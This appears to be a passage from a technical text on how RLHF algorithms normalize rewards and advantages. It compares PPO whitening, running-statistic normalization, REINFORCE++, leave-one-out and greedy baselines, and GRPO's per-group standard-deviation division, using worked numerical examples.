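OpenAI's next papers shifted reward scores but did not rescale them. In 2020 its researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The InstructGPT paper of 2022 did the same with demonstrations written by its labelers. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced the summarization work and trained reward models of each size with four random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters,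 the average validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while the spread of scores within each model was about 1.4 and varied by only 0.2. This is expected, since the loss determines differences between scores but not their level, and it suggests that the level needed correcting more than the spread did.

A shift is harmless only if it applies to every response. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place, and Huang and colleagues gave −1 to summaries without an end marker. If the original model's rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, a reward of −1 is one standard deviation below average. On another scale, the same number can be a mild penalty or even a bonus. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a properly finished summary scores −3.4, so the same text without its end marker would have received a higher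 reward of −1.

### Whitening rewards and advantages in PPO

OpenAI's 2019 code normalizes twice more during training. PPO assigns a reward to each token. In this code the reward is the token's KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. For each minibatch, the program computes the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of all the token rewards and replaces each reward $r$ by

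$$\tilde r = \frac{r - m}{s} + m.$$

It then computes advantages from these rewards and the value network's predictions, and whitens the advantages without adding their mean back. Because the KL penalty is already part of the rewards, whitening scales the penalty and the score by the same factor. The gain, which acts on the score alone, sets the balance between them.

The mean matters for rewards because PPO adds them up over a response. Subtracting the mean $m$ from every token's reward would lower the total for a response of $T$ tokens by $Tm$. This would change the training objective, favoring short responses if $m$ is positive and long ones if it is negative. In OpenAI's style tasks every response had 24 tokens, so the total would have changed by the same amount for all of them. An advantage, by contrast, multiplies the gradient of a single token's log-probability. Subtracting the batch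 mean from every advantage therefore acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, except that the batch mean depends slightly on each token's own advantage. It also corrects for a value network whose predictions are too low or too high across the whole batch.

Adding the mean back doesn't fully preserve the objective, because the code adds it back without dividing it by the standard deviation. Suppose every response in a batch has 24 tokens, with a reward of 2 on the last and 0 on the others. Then the mean $m$ is 0.083 and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.40. After whitening, the last token has a reward of 4.88 and each of the others has −0.125. The total for each response is still 2, but 23 tokens that had no reward now have a small penalty. Dividing by $s$ alone would have given 5.0 and zeros. When Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, it made summaries shorter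 and judges preferred them less often, although the difference in preference disappeared for summaries of similar length. The penalty per token could explain the shortening, if the program did not also apply it to the padding after a response.

Older PPO code for simulated robots avoids the problem by never subtracting a mean from the rewards. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) gives the procedure, which keeps a discounted running sum $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$ and divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the sums so far. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) replaced this divisor with a constant and got the same performance on simulated-robot tasks. Scaling the rewards more than doubled the average reward on three of those tasks.

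Reward whitening makes the value network's predictions harder to use after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) uses PPO's value network to guide text generation after training. It notes that whitening multiplies the rewards by a factor specific to each batch, and that the value network learns to predict the whitened returns. Nobody can then add the network's predictions to raw rewards without knowing that factor. The policy update is less sensitive, because whitening the advantages removes any constant factor that the rewards and the value predictions share.

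### Running averages and clipping

A program can also estimate the mean and standard deviation from all the rewards it has seen so far. PPO-max, the recipe that *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* recommends, normalizes rewards with their historical mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, clips the result to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$, and then adds the KL penalty:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\Big).$$

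The standard way to keep such statistics without storing old rewards is to update them with each new reward $r_n$:

$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{r_n - \mu_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad S_n = S_{n-1} + (r_n - \mu_{n-1})(r_n - \mu_n), \qquad \sigma_n = \sqrt{S_n/n}.$$

After prompt A's four scores, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Adding B's first score, −2, changes them to 4.4 and 3.26. The estimates stabilize after a few hundred rewards if the program adds rewards one at a time or uses the equivalent formula for batches. Rofunc, a robotics library with a routine of this kind, averages each batch before the update, so it estimates the standard deviation of batch averages. For independent rewards, this is smaller than the standard deviation of individual rewards by a factor of the square root of the batch size.

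Running statistics lag behind an improving policy. If the average reward climbs steadily from 0 to 4 and the rewards in each batch have a standard deviation of 1, the running mean at the end is only 2. The running standard deviation $\sigma$ has grown to about 1.5, because it includes the rise in the average reward as well as the spread within each batch. This is probably why Shen and colleagues saw their running standard deviation keep growing in their work on contrastive rewards. PPO-max applies the KL penalty after dividing the reward by $\sigma$, so a growing $\sigma$ also makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward.

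Clipping can remove more information when prompts have different offsets. One of the clipping limits in *Secrets of RLHF* was $\delta = 0.3$. Normalized over all eight scores, A's responses lie between 0.75 and 1.24 and B's between −1.02 and −0.97. Clipping at 0.3 would give every response to A a reward of 0.3 and every response to B a reward of −0.3, so the rewards would no longer distinguish between responses to the same prompt. The paper recommends a looser limit for a different reason. Higher rewards did not reliably mean better responses in human evaluation, which made the best limit hard to find.

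### What later code kept

Much of this has been abandoned, but parts survive. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO programs still subtract a fixed mean from the score and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both taken from a calibration dataset. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes computing both from each new batch instead. Reward whitening has become optional, but advantage whitening remains common. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) lists it as one of three techniques that PPO needs to work well on language models, and the PPO code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it at every call of the loss function. The plain REINFORCE code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* subtracts the batch's average reward without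 dividing. For methods that sample groups of responses, libraries now let users choose the divisor. Hugging Face's TRL, for example, has offered the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or none since 2025.

*Segmenting Text* also describes a case in which a shared scale fails. It trains a policy with a separate reward for each segment of a response, and early segments tend to score far below the overall average. Normalizing all segments with one mean and one standard deviation gave the early ones strongly negative rewards and produced a poor model. The paper's remedy was to predict the mean and standard deviation from a segment's position in the response. A shared scale causes the same problem across prompts if their average scores differ for reasons unrelated to response quality.

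### REINFORCE++

The modern case for a shared scale comes from Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*. They keep PPO's clipped objective but drop the value network. In the basic version, the policy writes one response to each prompt, and the advantage of token $t$ starts as the reward minus the KL penalties from that token to the end:

$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

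Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The program then subtracts the mean of all the advantages in the batch and divides by their standard deviation. With a budget of 1,024 responses, it can cover 1,024 different prompts, while a method that samples groups of four covers 256.

Hu and colleagues recommend a second version for reasoning problems and tasks with many steps. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward before normalizing over the batch. If the groups are of equal size, the centered rewards already average zero, so normalizing only divides them by the batch's standard deviation. This version puts the KL penalty in a separate term of the loss.

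Hu and colleagues say that the second version works with rewards of 0 and 1 or of −1 and 1, whereas the first does best with −1 and 1. The first version includes the KL penalty in the quantity it normalizes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the gap between right and wrong is half as large, so the penalty counts for twice as much. Without the penalty, normalization would turn both pairs of rewards into the same numbers.

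Their theoretical argument concerns the divisor in GRPO. They assume that the rewards for a prompt are $r_i = \theta + \epsilon_i$, where $\theta$ is the prompt's true average and the $\epsilon_i$ are independent normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$. The true advantage of response $i$ is then $\epsilon_i$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation $D$ of $N$ such rewards, and $D$ depends on $\epsilon_i$ itself:

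$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid \epsilon_i] = \frac{(N-1)^2}{N^2}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\epsilon_i^2.$$

An unusually good or bad response increases the divisor $D$ used to normalize its own reward. In a group of four, the expected value of $D^2$ is $0.56\sigma^2$ for a response of average quality and $1.31\sigma^2$ for a response two standard deviations from average. In a batch of 1024, the values are $0.998\sigma^2$ and $1.002\sigma^2$. Hu and colleagues conclude that the bias vanishes as the batch grows, and that batch normalization is "effectively unbiased."

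The algebra is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that the expected gradient becomes unbiased up to a common factor as the batch grows. This happens because the mean of a large batch is nearly a constant baseline and its standard deviation nearly a constant divisor. Even with infinitely many samples, the normalized advantage is $\epsilon_i/\sigma$ rather than $\epsilon_i$, which is acceptable only because a common factor doesn't change the gradient's direction. The proof also assumes a single true average $\theta$, while a batch of 1,024 prompts has 1,024 of them. In the basic version, the batch mean converges to the average over all prompts, so individual advantages remain wrong by the difference between each prompt's own average and the overall one.

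Larger groups would remove the same bias from GRPO, but each prompt would still have a different $\sigma$. The proof therefore does little to settle whether prompts should have different divisors. The second version of REINFORCE++ also keeps some bias. It subtracts a group mean that includes the response's own reward, which multiplies the expected advantage by $1 - 1/k$ for groups of $k$, however large the batch. If the groups are equally large, this factor is the same for every prompt, so it too only changes the step size.

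One of Hu and colleagues' two further objections to per-prompt scaling is that the advantage "explodes" when a group's rewards are almost equal and the divisor approaches zero. The advantage can't explode, because the numerator shrinks along with the divisor. No response in a group of $k$ can have a normalized advantage above $\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 1.7 for a group of four. But the scaling does make tiny differences in reward as large as substantial ones.

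REINFORCE++ also objects that per-prompt scaling causes overfitting, because it rewards a response for beating others to the same prompt instead of for being good in general. The paper reports that GRPO learned 30 competition questions almost perfectly and then failed on new ones. But the second version of REINFORCE++ also compares each response with others to the same prompt, as any group-mean baseline does. Any difference in overfitting between that version and GRPO must therefore come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which gives prompts whose rewards hardly vary as much weight as the others.

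### Which numbers the divisor comes from

"Dividing by the batch standard deviation" can mean two things. The program can measure the spread of the raw rewards, or the spread of the rewards after subtracting each group's mean. For prompts A and B the results are very different:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7, 6, 6, 5 | −2.0, −2.1, −2.1, −2.2 |
| Batch mean subtracted, divided by 4.08 | 1.24, 0.99, 0.99, 0.75 | −0.97, −0.99, −0.99, −1.02 |
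| Group means subtracted, divided by 4.08 | 0.25, 0, 0, −0.25 | 0.02, 0, 0, −0.02 |
| Group means subtracted, divided by 0.50 | 1.99, 0, 0, −1.99 | 0.20, 0, 0, −0.20 |

Whitening over all eight scores gives every response to prompt A a positive advantage and every response to prompt B a negative one. The update therefore raises the probability of A's worst response and lowers that of B's best. The effect of the offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels over many samples, but it can't cancel within a batch that has only one response per prompt.

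The earlier formula for the variance added by a poor baseline gives the size of this noise. If the gradients of different responses are about equally large, the best baseline for each prompt is close to that prompt's average score, which differs from the batch mean by 4.05 points for both prompts. The extra variance is proportional to the square of that difference, 16.4, while the variance of the scores within a prompt is only 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B. A batch of a thousand prompts averages out some of this noise, but matching the performance of per-prompt baselines would take far larger batches unless the prompts' average scores are close together.

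Subtracting the group means first solves this problem, and the divisor then affects only the overall size of the advantages. The raw spread is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because it depends on the prompts' offsets. Adding 100 to all of A's scores would increase the raw spread to about 54 and shrink every advantage accordingly, while the centered spread would stay at 0.50. The version of REINFORCE++ with group means computes its divisor from the centered rewards. The basic version has no group means to subtract, so its divisor includes the gaps between prompts.

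### How Adam cancels a shared constant

The eightfold difference between the last two rows of the table would matter a great deal in plain gradient ascent. With Adam, as noted earlier, a shared factor nearly cancels. The optimizer changes each parameter by

$$\alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the parameter's gradient and of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In this formula, only $\varepsilon$ keeps a shared factor from cancelling exactly.

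The effect of $\varepsilon$ depends on the size of the gradients. Huang and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a thousand times the usual default of $10^{-8}$. For a parameter with $\sqrt{\hat v} = 10^{-4}$, dividing the rewards by eight then shrinks the step by 39%. With the default, the step would shrink by less than 0.1%.

Hugging Face found that gradients in this kind of training can be small enough for the optimizer's constant $\varepsilon$ to matter. PyTorch places $\varepsilon$ differently in the formula than the TensorFlow version OpenAI used, which makes it effectively much smaller in PyTorch during the first steps. After two passes over the same batch, the PyTorch policy had moved about six times as far as the TensorFlow policy, measured by approximate KL divergence. A custom optimizer with TensorFlow's formula brought the divergence back to OpenAI's level. The updates would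 have been nearly identical in both libraries if $\varepsilon$ had been negligible, so a change in reward scale would probably have affected those early steps too.

Gradient clipping also makes the scale of the rewards matter. Suppose gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, and their lengths vary between 0.1 and 0.4 from step to step, so clipping has no effect. If the rewards are eight times larger, the lengths vary between 0.8 and 3.2, and clipping reduces most of them to exactly 1. The steps with the largest gradients then count for less than they would without clipping.

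If the KL penalty is a separate term of the loss, as in the second version of REINFORCE++, dividing the centered rewards by a larger number makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward. Dividing the rewards of A and B by 4.08 instead of 0.50 makes it about eight times as strong. Adam can't restore the balance, because it rescales only the sum of the reward and penalty gradients.

Finally, the batch standard deviation varies during training. Part of this variation is sampling error, which is small for large batches (about 2% for 1,024 independent, normally distributed rewards). The rest comes from changes in the policy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 95% during a run with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the raw rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.22, so batch normalization gradually more than doubles the multiplier on each reward. Adam compensates for slow changes like this one,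 because with its default settings $\hat v$ averages over roughly the last thousand steps. It can't compensate for jumps from one batch to the next, so a batch with an unusually small spread affects the parameters more than it would with a fixed divisor.

None of this changes the relative sizes of advantages across prompts within a batch. With a shared divisor, the best and worst responses to prompt A have advantages ten times as large as those for prompt B, and most of each update comes from prompts whose reward scores vary widely.

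## The view that each prompt needs a baseline and no rescaling

Dividing by the same number for both prompts leaves prompt A's advantages ten times as large as prompt B's. Some researchers think this ratio is right, and that a program should subtract a baseline for each prompt without rescaling the result.

They argue that preference training leaves each prompt's offset undetermined, but that score differences within a prompt are meaningful because they predict how often judges prefer one response to another. Those differences are larger for A, so choosing well matters more there and A should influence the update more. The scale is even less open to question with verifiable rewards, because the average of 0-or-1 rewards is the success rate. A per-prompt baseline removes the arbitrary offset, and the expected gradient is still that of the average reward. Liu and colleagues take this position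 with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation (or by response length).

### Using the other responses as a baseline

Nobody knows a prompt's expected reward, but a program that samples several responses can estimate it. Suppose the policy independently generates $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and write $s_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The leave-one-out baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the other responses:

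$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - b_i)\, s_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) used this estimator in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* to train a network that plans short routes between cities. The network needed less training data to reach the same performance. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to preference training of language models in *Back to Basics*, where it is called RLOO.

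The proof that it is unbiased takes two steps. Multiplying out the sum gives terms of the form $r_i s_i$, whose expectation is the true gradient, and terms of the form $-r_j s_i$ with $j \neq i$. Because the policy generates $y_i$ and $y_j$ independently,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_j\, s_i] = \mathbb{E}[r_j]\;\mathbb{E}[s_i] = 0,$$

since the expected gradient of a log-probability is zero. This holds for any reward and any group of at least two responses. It does assume that the current policy generated the responses, so taking several gradient steps on one batch, as PPO does, adds a bias of its own.

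For the two example prompts, the calculation is:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, score | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean of the other three | 5.67 | 6 | 6 | 6.33 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Prompt B, score | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Mean of the other three | −2.13 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.07 |
| Leave-one-out advantage | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

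Both offsets are gone.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO subtract the mean $\mu$ of the whole group, which includes the response's own reward. The baseline proof doesn't cover that case, but a line of algebra does. Since $\mu = \frac{1}{G}\big(r_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)$,

$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, state this identity and conclude that these methods do not differ in their baselines. For prompt A, subtracting the group mean gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, which is three quarters of the leave-one-out advantages. The expected gradient shrinks by the same factor but keeps its direction, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

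The factor does matter in two cases. If group sizes differ, subtracting the group mean halves the gradient for a prompt with two responses but preserves 94% of it for a prompt with sixteen. If the KL penalty is a separate term of the loss, subtracting the mean in groups of four makes the penalty a third stronger relative to the reward. The leave-one-out baseline avoids both problems without extra computation.

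### ReMax and the greedy response

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses only one extra response per prompt. This response is generated greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and its reward is the baseline for the sampled response. Subtracting it also removes the prompt's offset. The estimate is unbiased because the greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current parameters, not on what the policy samples. Unlike the stored responses of Shen and colleagues, this baseline keeps up with the policy as it improves.

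ReMax was meant to replace PPO's value network, which is usually as large as the policy. Each PPO step generates one response per prompt and trains two networks, while each ReMax step generates two responses and trains one network. On Llama 2 7B, ReMax spent 10.6 seconds per step on generation and 25.8 on backpropagation, compared with 5.1 and 52.9 for PPO. A pass over the data took 2.8 hours with ReMax and 6.0 with PPO, and both methods reached an average reward of 5.13. In an earlier test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE without a baseline did not raise the reward much.

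The greedy response's reward can be far from the expected reward. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the baseline is also 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is correct, a correct sample has an advantage of zero and only wrong samples change the policy. Li and colleagues prove that their baseline lowers the variance only for one-token responses with two options, when the better option has a probability of at most one half. They conjecture that it also does so in the remaining cases. Their proof drops a factor equal to the baseline, so it requires positive rewards. With scores of 1 and −1 and equal probabilities, the gradient estimate for the two-response policy from the first section has zero variance without a baseline. Subtracting either score raises the variance to 0.25.

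ReMax also never trains on the greedy response. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer RLOO because every response both contributes to the gradient and serves as a baseline for the others. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, found support for this outside language modelling. They measured gradient variance on a small image model with four samples per update. The logarithm of the variance was 13.8 without a baseline, 8.5 with extra samples used only as a baseline, and 7.1 when the samples served as baselines for each other. ReMax is now used mainly as a point of comparison, for example in *SPPO* (2026), which tests it on reasoning models.

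### How close the group average comes to a perfect baseline

A baseline estimated from three or seven other responses is noisy, and the theory of U-statistics gives the exact effect of that noise. A U-statistic averages a symmetric function over all pairs (or triples, and so on) of observations in a sample. For example, the ordinary sample variance is the average of half the squared difference over all pairs.

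Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that the leave-one-out gradient is a U-statistic too. It is the average over all pairs of responses of

$$h_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j).$$

This is the estimate that Wu and colleagues computed from two responses per prompt. A group of four averages six such comparisons.

A standard decomposition of U-statistics then splits the estimate into three uncorrelated parts. They are the prompt's true gradient, the noise that would remain if the baseline were the true expected reward, and the extra noise from estimating that baseline. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact mean squared error for a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

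$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ the noise that remains with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ the noise added by estimating the baseline. For the two-response policy with scores of 11 and 9, $c_1$ is zero because there is only one prompt, $c_2$ is zero because a perfect baseline removes all the noise, and $c_3$ is 0.5. The variance is 0.25 with two sampled responses and 0.04 with four. Without a baseline, it would be 12.5 and 6.25.

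The last term shrinks faster than the second as groups grow. If $c_2$ and $c_3$ are equal, estimating the baseline adds 14% to the noise within prompts for groups of eight, and under 2% for the groups of 64 in the original GRPO work. Zhou and colleagues conclude that for large groups the leave-one-out gradient is as accurate as an oracle gradient, which uses the true expected reward as its baseline. They also prove that, in the limit as groups grow, no baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a more accurate gradient.

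This optimality result assumes that the length of a response's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. The assumption fails for the policy in the first section that gives the better response 90% of the time, which is why that policy's best baseline is not its average reward. The paper's title refers to GRPO, but its main theorems concern the estimator without division by the standard deviation, and a supplement treats the division separately. The main theorems are therefore better evidence for the plain baseline than for GRPO as its developers published it.

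The formula also gives the best group size for a fixed number of responses $N = BG$. Larger groups estimate the baseline better but leave room for fewer prompts, and the two effects balance at

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

If $c_3$ is 49 times $c_1$, the best size is 8. Zhou and colleagues argue that the best size depends on the data and the model but not on the length of training. Gong and colleagues found that the size with the lowest gradient error shifted during training. They therefore re-estimate that size every 50 steps and report better models than with fixed sizes.

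### Weighting the baseline token by token

The variance-minimizing baseline gives more weight to responses with large gradients, while the group mean weights all responses equally. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives sufficient conditions for the expected reward to be the best baseline anyway. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that gradient lengths vary widely within real groups, and that the ranking of responses by accumulated gradient length changes as the text goes on. They derive a separate baseline for each token position $t$. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the squared gradient lengths of tokens 1 to $t$, and $R_t$ the reward still to come, which is just the final reward if the response has a single score. The baseline is

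$$B_t^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[W_t R_t]}{\mathbb{E}[W_t]}.$$

Their theorem shows that $B_t^*$ minimizes a weighted squared error that stands in for the gradient's variance, under structural conditions that connect the two.

Computing $W_t$ exactly would require a backward pass for every token. They replace each token's squared gradient length with a number that depends only on the model's output probabilities:

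$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2.$$

If the policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, $\hat w_t$ is 0.5. If one token has a probability of 99%, $\hat w_t$ is 0.0002 when the policy picks it and 1.96 when it picks the other. A response gains weight wherever the policy was unsure or picked an unlikely token. Suppose a group has rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each wrong response has three times the accumulated weight of each correct one. The baseline is then 0.25 instead of 0.5, so each wrong response has an advantage of −0.25 and each correct one has an advantage of 0.75.

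The paper reports that groups of four with this baseline performed as well as groups of 32 while using over 65% fewer tokens, and that training of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed stable where the comparison methods collapsed. The practical version computes the baseline from the whole group, including the response itself, and the paper calls the resulting bias small and the same in kind as the group mean's. But the group mean's bias is a common factor that the learning rate can absorb, whereas this baseline's bias weights each response differently, so no constant can correct it. Leaving each response out of its own baseline would remove the bias entirely.

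### Why dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the proof

The leave-one-out proof works because the baseline $b_i$ is independent of response $i$. GRPO's divisor $D$ depends on response $i$, so the expectation of $r_j s_i / D$ no longer splits into a product with one factor equal to zero.

Groups of two make the effect easy to see. With two different rewards, $D$ is half the gap between them, so the advantages are always 1 and −1, however large the gap. Suppose that a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, which score 10, 1 and 0 and are equally probable. Averaged over the other member of the group, their advantages are:

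| Score | Leave-one-out advantage | Advantage after dividing by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −2.67 | 0 |
| 0 | −3.67 | −0.67 |

To raise the expected reward, the policy should move away from the response that scores 1 almost as strongly as from the one that scores 0. After the division, the update no longer directly lowers the probability of the middle response. The policy is now trained to maximize how often its response scores higher than another of its own samples. This is a different objective, and changing the learning rate cannot turn one gradient into the other.

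With verifiable rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation does less harm, because it biases only how much each prompt counts. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of a group's correct and incorrect responses, and let $\sigma$ be the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that the update is $\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$ with the division and $\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$ without it, so within a group the division changes only the length of the update. The expected difference $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is the same for every group with both correct and incorrect responses, however many are correct, so the average update for a prompt still points in the direction that raises its success rate.

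Leaving response $i$ out of the divisor as well as the baseline would repair the direction for any reward. Write $D_{-i}$ for the standard deviation of the other rewards, and assume it is never zero. It is independent of $y_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r_i - b_i}{D_{-i}}\, s_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{D_{-i}}\Big]\, \nabla_\theta J_x(\theta),$$

where $J_x$ is the expected reward for prompt $x$. But the multiplier $\mathbb{E}[1/D_{-i}]$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the sum over prompts is no longer the gradient of the average reward. Even knowing each prompt's true standard deviation would not solve this. Liu and colleagues object to the unequal weights on these grounds, under the name "question-level difficulty bias."

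A biased gradient can be the better choice if it is much less noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off in PPO by varying $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1. Lower values rely more on the value network's predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward was highest at the unbiased setting, $\lambda = 1$, and fell with each reduction. They argue that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on few tokens, so its gradients are not very noisy. This is consistent with the failure of plain REINFORCE in the ReMax experiments, because that run had no baseline, while the run with $\lambda = 1$ subtracted a learned one. The experiment supports caution about bias in general, but it is weak evidence about GRPO's divisor, because the bias it tested came from a value network's errors.

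### What it costs to keep the raw scale

An unbiased gradient follows the reward, including any flaws in its scale. If B's rewards have a narrow spread because the reward model compresses its scores on unfamiliar topics, the policy learns little from prompts like B, even if its answers to them differ greatly in quality. We can't detect this compression from the leave-one-out estimate.

Prompts with widely spread scores also dominate the batch, just as they do with a shared divisor. The imbalance in noise is worse than the imbalance in advantages, because variance grows with the square of the scale. If the gradients are otherwise similar, one prompt like A adds as much noise to the update as a hundred like B. In a run that combines mathematics problems scored 0 or 1 with essays that a reward model scores from −5 to 5, the essays will likewise determine most of each update unless the developer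 rescales one of the two rewards by hand.

The overall reward scale also needs attention, because switching to a reward model with more widely spread scores weakens any separate KL penalty relative to the reward.

Finally, the baseline requires several responses to each prompt. Li and colleagues could dismiss the time needed for an extra response in 2023, when generating text was much faster than backpropagation. Gong and colleagues note that generation accounts for most of the computation when responses contain long reasoning. Generating more responses to each prompt then leaves less computation for new prompts, and a prompt's responses contribute nothing to the gradient if they all receive the same reward.

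## The view that each prompt should be divided by its own standard deviation

The original form of GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group of responses, then divides by the group's standard deviation, so a prompt with closely spaced scores can move the policy as much as one with widely spaced scores. One argument for the division is that the units of a reward may differ from prompt to prompt. Another is that the policy can safely take longer steps on prompts whose rewards vary little.

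### The GRPO advantage and the reasons for it

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions. The policy wrote 64 responses to each question, and a learned reward model scored them. Every token of response $i$ then received the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

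The standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.71 for prompt A and 0.071 for prompt B, so the four responses to either prompt have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Some programs divide the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$, and *SPPO* analyzes this version. It gives advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. The two versions differ by the same factor for all groups of equal size, so the choice affects only the step size.

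*DeepSeekMath* gives three reasons for comparing responses within a group. The comparison replaces PPO's value network, which saves memory and computation. A value network is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one. Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses to the same question, so an advantage that is relative to the group suits them.

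These reasons support subtracting the group's mean but don't address dividing by its standard deviation. The third counts slightly against dividing, which discards the size of the score differences, even though training on comparisons does determine that size. The paper's experiments don't settle whether to divide either, because they compare GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples, which uses neither a baseline nor a divisor.

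### Rewards without fixed units

The clearest case for the division is its effect on units. Suppose that a reward model's scores for one prompt change from $r_i$ to $a r_i + c$, with $a$ positive. The group mean becomes $a\mu + c$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a\mu + c)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The advantages stay the same even if $a$ and $c$ differ from prompt to prompt. *SetGRPO* (2026) checks this property on stored groups of responses. Shifting or scaling all rewards in a group left the training coefficients unchanged, while changes that affect responses individually can alter them. A shared divisor gives a weaker guarantee because it cancels only a factor common to all prompts.

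Dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation helps if the scale of the rewards is unknown. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes the scale of neural reward models as sometimes unclear or dependent on the instance. If a reward model compresses its scores tenfold on prompts like B, the division exactly undoes the compression. A developer can also switch to a reward model with a different scale without retuning the learning rate or the KL weight.

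The division also equalizes the total size of the advantages. In any group whose rewards are not all equal,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - \mu)^2 = G.$$

The sum is 4 for both A and B. If the responses' gradients are similar in length and roughly orthogonal, every such group adds about the same amount of noise to the update, which removes the hundredfold imbalance between A and B.

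The invariance to scale applies only to the total reward, and many recipes add up several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for style. Multiplying the style reward by ten changes the balance between them, and dividing the sum by its standard deviation doesn't restore it. *MO-GRPO* avoids this by normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding them.

The division also cancels weights that a developer wants to keep. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to answer the same question about several versions of a photograph that differ in one small detail. To encourage the policy to get all versions right, they multiply the advantages for each version by a factor that grows with the policy's success rate on the other versions. Dividing by each version's standard deviation would remove this factor, so they divide by one number for the whole batch. Likewise,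 doubling the rewards for an important prompt has no effect in GRPO, so the developer has to apply the weight after the division.

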